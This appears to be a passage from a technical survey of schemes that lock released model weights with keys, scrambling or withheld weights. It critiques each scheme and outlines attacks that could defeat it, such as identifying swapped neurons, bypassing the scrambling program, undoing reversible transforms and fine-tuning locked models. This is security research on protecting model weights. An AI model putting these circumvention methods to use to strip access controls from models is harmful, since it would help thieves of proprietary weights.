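The third attack tries to identify which components the key moves. El Feghali and colleagues noticed that after private training, the swapped neurons tended to have smaller weights than the rest. They ranked the neurons in each layer by weight size and flagged the smallest, assuming the attacker knew how many the key moves. In the biography model, 54% of the flagged neurons were in the key. This is also the F1 score, because the attacker flags exactly as many neurons as the key contains. Random flagging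 would score about 5%.

The attacker would therefore correctly identify about 950 of the 1,756 neurons, wrongly flag about 800 others, and still not know where any of them belonged. The same method scored 52% on the Spanish model. On the model with three keys, it scored 33% for neurons and 50% for attention heads. The researchers suggest that training several levels in turn makes the trace less consistent. But they also trained that model without the small penalty on the swapped weights, which could be part of the reason, since such a penalty tends to keep weights small.

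The training method may leave a better clue than weight size. Pretraining updates the swapped weights only in the keyed arrangement, so each swapped neuron should suit the layer the key moves it to. An attacker could look for neurons that seem out of place in their published layer and check which other layer they resemble. If this worked, it would reveal which neurons the key moves and roughly where they go. The size test can't detect this mismatch, and the researchers' proposed remedy of making the swapped weights as large as the others wouldn't necessarily hide it.

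### Stated limits and later work

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that results from models of 180 and 650 million parameters can't show how the design would behave at the size of leading models, where the two arrangements might interfere in new ways or leak more. They did not test adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around the particular lock, such as a structured search for the key or attacks that combine traces in the weights with knowledge of the task. They offer no proof of security and say the partial-key result is not a formal guarantee.

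No outside team seems to have published an attack on the design. The main follow-up is a set of models from McGill University's language research group, with about 20 to 650 million parameters. The group publishes the key next to the weights, as in McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, so these files are for research and protect nothing. The smallest, McGill-NLP's *TLM-20M*, has 22 million parameters and was trained on 2.2 billion tokens of web text. The group also trained a counterpart without a key, using the same architecture and amount of text, which would make a good control.

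The model pages list only web text as training data, so anyone attacking these models would first have to train something private into the keyed arrangement. This would take little computing power because the models have only 22 million parameters. A small team could add Spanish, run the missing fine-tuning test, and measure how the loss changes as correct and incorrect swaps accumulate.

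## Locks that scramble or withhold part of the model

El Feghali and colleagues leave every weight in the published file. Other designers scramble the numbers a model computes while it runs, or withhold some of its weights.

### Scrambling before the output layer

A language model's last layer turns the final residual stream h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, scrambles h just before this layer. If U stands for the last layer's weights, the scores are

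with the key: U T⁻¹ T h = U h

without the key: U T h.

T is an orthonormal matrix, a kind of rotation. It mixes up the entries of h, and its inverse T⁻¹ restores them exactly. For each request with a valid key, a small program on the server makes a new T from a stored secret and cancels its effect. Changing T between requests did not change the answers to any of the six test prompts.

Khan also trains the model on two versions of each example. The version with a key has a good answer, and the version without one has a short marker meaning "blocked". The three keys are for general questions, coding and maths. On small versions of Llama and Qwen, the right key unlocked at least 91% of prompts in its area, and a wrong key unlocked at most 10%.

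Without a key, both models scored zero on summarising and maths. But the server returns the marker without generating anything, so they would have scored zero even if the scrambling did nothing. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is more informative because Khan ran the scrambled model to compute it. Llama's perplexity rose from 31 with the key to 1.25 million without it. A model that gave every token equal probability would score about 128,000, so the locked model must strongly favour other tokens, presumably the marker's.

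Khan assumes an attacker who can send any prompt but can't reach the server's secret or remove the scrambling program. Someone who has the weights can run the model without that program, so the last layer receives h, as it does for a user with the key. The only remaining protection is the model's training to output the marker when the prompt has no key, which amounts to a password lock. This lock may not work without the scrambling program, because the model learned to produce the marker from scrambled numbers. If it does work, the Greenblatt study suggests that training on a few good examples would remove it.

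In these tests, an attacker could also download the original models for free, without Khan's training. On a sample of about 20 maths problems, the original Llama got 94% right, while the locked version got 67% with its key. The locked version was much better at summarising, so a thief would benefit from some effects of the extra training but not all of them.

Khan describes the method as practical access control and leaves it to the operator to prevent removal of the program. An operator who can do that can also refuse requests that lack a key, as the server already does. The scrambling therefore adds little and slows the models by about 40%.

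### Why reversible changes are cheap to undo

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, study a different kind of lock, one without a credential. Anyone can run their model, but retraining it is meant to be expensive. They measure such a lock by the cheapest attack that reaches a chosen level of performance p. If f is the original model and g the locked one, the lock has strength κ when

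cost of bringing g to p ≥ κ × cost of bringing f to p.

The cost is in GPU-hours and includes any search for good training settings. They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works.

They sort earlier methods into three groups. Symmetry-based locks change the weights without changing the model's answers. For example, many networks use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive number a,

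(a W₂) ReLU(a⁻¹ W₁ x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ x).

A large value of a makes fine-tuning unstable, because the second matrix magnifies every small change to the first. But an attacker can see that one matrix has unusually large values and the other unusually small ones, and rebalance them. As with the scaled layer in Rosati and colleagues' experiment, the difficulty of fine-tuning comes from how the owner represented the weights.

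An owner can also put a rotation, or any other reversible matrix A, between two neighbouring matrices:

(W₂ A⁻¹)(A W₁) = W₂ W₁.

The attacker can cancel A without finding it by multiplying the two published matrices together, then split the product again in a standard way. This requires some matrix arithmetic and no training data, so the attack takes barely more work than fine-tuning the original model, and κ stays close to 1.

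Barrier-based locks insert a component that makes the training signal vanish or explode on its way back through the model. The attacker will remove the component if it is easy to separate from the rest, but hiding it better makes it harder to preserve the model's quality. Penalty-based locks use training to search for weights that work well now but respond badly to further training. Sakamoto and colleagues call this self-defeating, because the owner relies on the same kind of optimisation that the lock is supposed to hinder. They tried it on a tiny two-layer network for reading handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run found weights as hard to train further as those produced by a simple rescaling that keeps the network's answers the same. The network is much simpler than a language model, so this only suggests that the approach fails.

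Their own method replaces blocks of the model with very deep stacks of thin layers that give nearly the same output. Running these stacks takes fairly little computation, but training has to keep track of what happens in every layer. Fine-tuning a locked 0.6-billion-parameter model to the same loss as the original took at least 6.4 times as much computation, and 109 times as many GPU-hours with unoptimised code. At those ratios, a one-hour attack on a password lock would take between six hours and four and a half days. An attacker can also convert the stacks back into ordinary layers, using roughly the same resources as the owner used to create the lock, and then share the result.

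### What a secure release would have to guarantee

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, use ideas from cryptography to define secure weight release. The owner turns the original weights W into a released version W′, and each definition is a game that the attacker tries to win.

| Game | What the attacker gets | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
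| Weight recovery | W′ | Produces weights that match W within a small tolerance |
| Efficient inference | W′ and a question | Produces the right answer with less computation than running W′ takes |
| Indistinguishability | W′ and two original models, one of which the owner turned into W′ | Says which one it was |

A scheme is secure in the first two games if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. In the third game, an attacker can be right half the time by guessing, so success is measured as 2 × |chance of being right − ½|, which is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for one who is always right.

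Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in either of the last two games also resists weight recovery. For instance, an attacker who can recover W with few resources can run the model and so win the efficiency game. The reverse isn't true, because an attacker may get a fast, accurate model whose weights look nothing like W. Resistance to weight recovery is therefore a weak guarantee, and a scheme that lacks it is badly broken.

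Yang and colleagues applied this to TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series that gives nearly the same results. The owner keeps the fast version and releases one that runs up to eight times slower. Yang and colleagues recovered the original weights from the coefficients alone, because each hidden weight had affected several coefficients, which together contained enough information to work it out. Across six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, they recovered at least 99.76% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost about $0.22.

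Owners of a credential-locked model need to know what quality an attacker can reach with a given budget. None of the three games quite measures this, so owners still need experiments to find out. An attacker who fine-tunes a locked model until it works perfectly doesn't win the weight-recovery game, because the new weights don't match the original ones. The indistinguishability game is too strict. Any lock that publishes most of the weights unchanged will fail it, since the attacker only has to compare the released file with the two originals.

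### Withholding the largest weights

A password-locked model still contains the hidden ability. If the owner withholds weights instead, the attacker has to relearn what those weights did or train the rest of the model to compensate, and might have spent the same effort on another model. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can stop an attacker who can afford to train an equivalent model, or to distil one, which means training it to copy the original's outputs. For a given level of quality, the stolen file saves the attacker

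cost of the cheapest substitute − cost of repairing the stolen file.

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) present AdaLoc, which ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights. It saves the weights of the top 5% as the key and sets them to zero in the published model. An authorised user writes the saved values back. When the owner later adapts the model to a new task, training changes only the weights in the key, so customers need a new key but not a new copy of the whole model.

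Such updates broke earlier locks of this type. Wang and colleagues took image classifiers locked by three earlier methods and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, as an owner might. Afterwards, the classifiers got 80% to 93% of pictures right without a key. AdaLoc's classifier got 10% right without the key, which is chance level, and 91.26% with it.

The paper also proves that zeroing a share α of the weights in each of L layers leaves at most (1 − α)ᴸ of the variance in the network's output. Zeroing 5% of the weights in each of 50 layers, for example, leaves less than 8%. But a classifier picks the category with the highest score, and shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change which is highest, so the measured drop in accuracy to chance is better evidence that the lock works.

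For the restoration attack, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the whole locked model, knows its architecture and has up to a fifth of the training data, but can't break into the secure hardware that stores the key. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the most successful attack on each of three image datasets.

| Collection | With key | Without key | After fine-tuning | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
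| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.60 | 10.01 | 28.3 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.26 | 10.00 | 26.6 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 88.88 | 1.02 | 6.1 | 0.06 |

These figures are less impressive when compared with those for a substitute model. The attack used 10,000 pictures, a fifth of CIFAR-10. The network that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch reached 49.1%, nearly twice the attack's result, with only 1,280. A real attacker could do better still by starting from a free network that already recognises everyday objects, as Wang and colleagues did when they built their own classifiers.

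An attack that does so much worse than starting from scratch is probably a poor attack. Wang and colleagues don't say how long they trained or which learning rates they tried. The zeros may also have hindered the attack. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, ordinary training can't change them, as with the zeroed layer in Rosati and colleagues' experiment. An attack that left the zeros in place would have had to work without the most important neurons. The test is therefore weak evidence of how hard the missing weights are to relearn.

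Wang and colleagues call reconstructing the missing weights "computationally infeasible" and cite an estimate that cracking a network could take a supercomputer millions of years. But the attacker only needs weights that work, as the attack on passport locks showed. The attacker can also see where the missing weights were from the zeros in the published file, and can infer from the selection rule that they were large. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that exploit that rule to future work.

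AdaLoc was tested on classifiers, and its key could be too big to store securely for a large language model. For a model with seven billion parameters, the key would contain 350 million numbers, or about 700 megabytes at 16 bits each. The secure memory proposed for storing it usually holds about 10 megabytes.

### Removing the strongest patterns

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) withhold far less of the model in *LoREnc*. Their lock is for models on phones, where the attacker can copy all the ordinary files. They assume that the key stays safe in protected hardware and that the attacker may try limited fine-tuning or methods for reconstructing weights.

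Any matrix of weights W is a sum of simple patterns, each made from two lists of numbers, and a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) sorts them by strength. LoREnc takes the four strongest patterns, L, out of each matrix and publishes W − L. The owner also supplies LoRA adapters that suit the model to particular tasks, each of which adds a small matrix D to W. LoREnc adds the missing patterns to the adapter, then splits the total into a published part P and a secret key K:

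P + K = L + D, so (W − L) + P + K = W + D.

A user with the key therefore gets exactly the adapted model. LoREnc also applies a random rotation to the two matrices that make up P. The rotation cancels in their product, so it only makes the file look more like an ordinary adapter. It is one of the reversible changes that Sakamoto and colleagues describe.

In the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the extra patterns contain about 1.7 million numbers, or 0.2% of the size of the network they belong to. Without the patterns, Stable Diffusion produces shapeless images, and GPT-2, an old language model, repeats the same word and quotation mark.

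Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned the locked image model on between 100 and 100,000 samples, with one pass through each set. They did the same to a model locked with NNSplitter, an earlier method that also withholds selected weights. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its description. The original model scores 0.267.

| Training samples | LoREnc | R | NNSplitter | R |
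|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0 | 0.187 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.13 | 0.240 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.28 | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.62 | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.76 | 0.251 | 0.80 |

LoREnc is clearly the stronger of the two, but Ahn and colleagues overstate its protection when they say it "consistently prevents meaningful [foundation model] recovery". The attack closed three-quarters of the gap, which is a meaningful recovery, at least by this measure, and the score was still rising when the samples ran out.

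Training on the data only once favours the owner most in the smallest runs, because 100 samples allow very few training steps. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on a single demonstration hundreds of times. The missing patterns may be harder to restore, but a single pass over 100 samples is too short to show whether they are. NNSplitter's score fell when the number of samples rose from 10,000 to 100,000, which suggests that the settings didn't suit every run.

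LoREnc reports no comparison with a model trained from scratch, but a new image generator would surely learn very little from one pass through 100,000 pictures. In GoodDiffusion's sharpening task, by contrast, a new model soon overtook the stolen one. If Stable Diffusion weren't already free, the locked file would have saved the attacker most of the cost of building it. A more informative attack would train a small LoRA adapter, which has the same form as the missing part, until it stopped improving.

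LoREnc also resisted Spectral DeTuning, which compares several adapted versions of a model to recover their shared original. The reconstructed weights stayed far from the true ones, while two simpler ways of choosing the key did not resist the attack. This result shows resistance to weight recovery, the weakest of Yang and colleagues' guarantees, but an attacker might still find different weights that work.

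### A key held in the chip

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the key inside the chip that runs the model. They assume an attacker has every published weight and a small part of the training data, and can send questions to an authorised copy and study the answers. They also assume the attacker can't read the key or use the chip to run an unauthorised model.

LLA locks neurons in a single block of a language model. The chip shuffles their outputs according to the key before passing them to the next matrix of weights, and the owner stores that matrix in a matching order. Unlike a permutation key that moves whole neurons, this moves only the outputs. If a stands for the outputs, R for a rotation, K for the secret shuffle and W for the original matrix, the block computes

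a R K (K⁻¹ R⁻¹ W) = a W.

The published file contains R and the product of the three matrices in brackets. On a chip with the wrong key, the shuffles don't cancel, so the outputs are multiplied by the wrong weights.

LLA picks neurons that contribute to a few unusually large values, because a language model depends on these values far more than on most others. Without the rotation R, an attacker could look for the few neurons that matter most, put them in the right order and ignore the rest. R spreads their influence over all the protected neurons, which makes a partly correct key less useful even though the attacker can see R.

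Li and colleagues attacked four language models with about four or eight billion parameters. Their best search started from an approximate shuffle and adjusted it by gradient descent until the locked model's answers resembled the authorised copy's. Each run lasted up to two hours, and they kept the best of three. The search put at most 86% of protected neurons back in the right position, a measure they call fidelity, when 256 neurons were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were.

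Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't recover the model's original abilities, but the best search made progress against both keys in two hours. The key shuffles neurons in groups of 16, so a random guess would place about 6% of them correctly. The search placed about 220 of 256 neurons correctly with the smaller key, compared with 16 by chance, and about 3,100 of 8,192 with the larger key, compared with 512 by chance. Someone trying to steal a valuable model could search for much longer than two hours, and a run of several days would show whether the search stalls or keeps improving.

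Fidelity also differs from R, because a model with 86% of its protected neurons in place could be nearly as good as the original or still useless. Li and colleagues also tested the attacked models on general knowledge and text prediction. The results varied between models, but longer keys consistently gave better protection. Shuffling also improved on an older kind of key that flips the signs of neurons' outputs. The same search recovered every bit of a sign-flipping key on one of the models.

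The most obvious alternative to attacking the key is to fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues argue that training with a wrong key can take more resources than training from scratch, but they didn't test this. It seems unlikely for a lock confined to one block. In the four-billion-parameter model with the simplest design, the two matrices in that block contain about 57 million parameters, or 1.4% of the total, and the rest of the model is intact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could distil a replacement for the whole block. The attack should therefore be compared with training one new block inside a finished model, which should take far fewer resources than training a new model. Fine-tuning a copy whose locked block contains random weights, with the same data and budget, would show whether the scrambled weights help the attacker.
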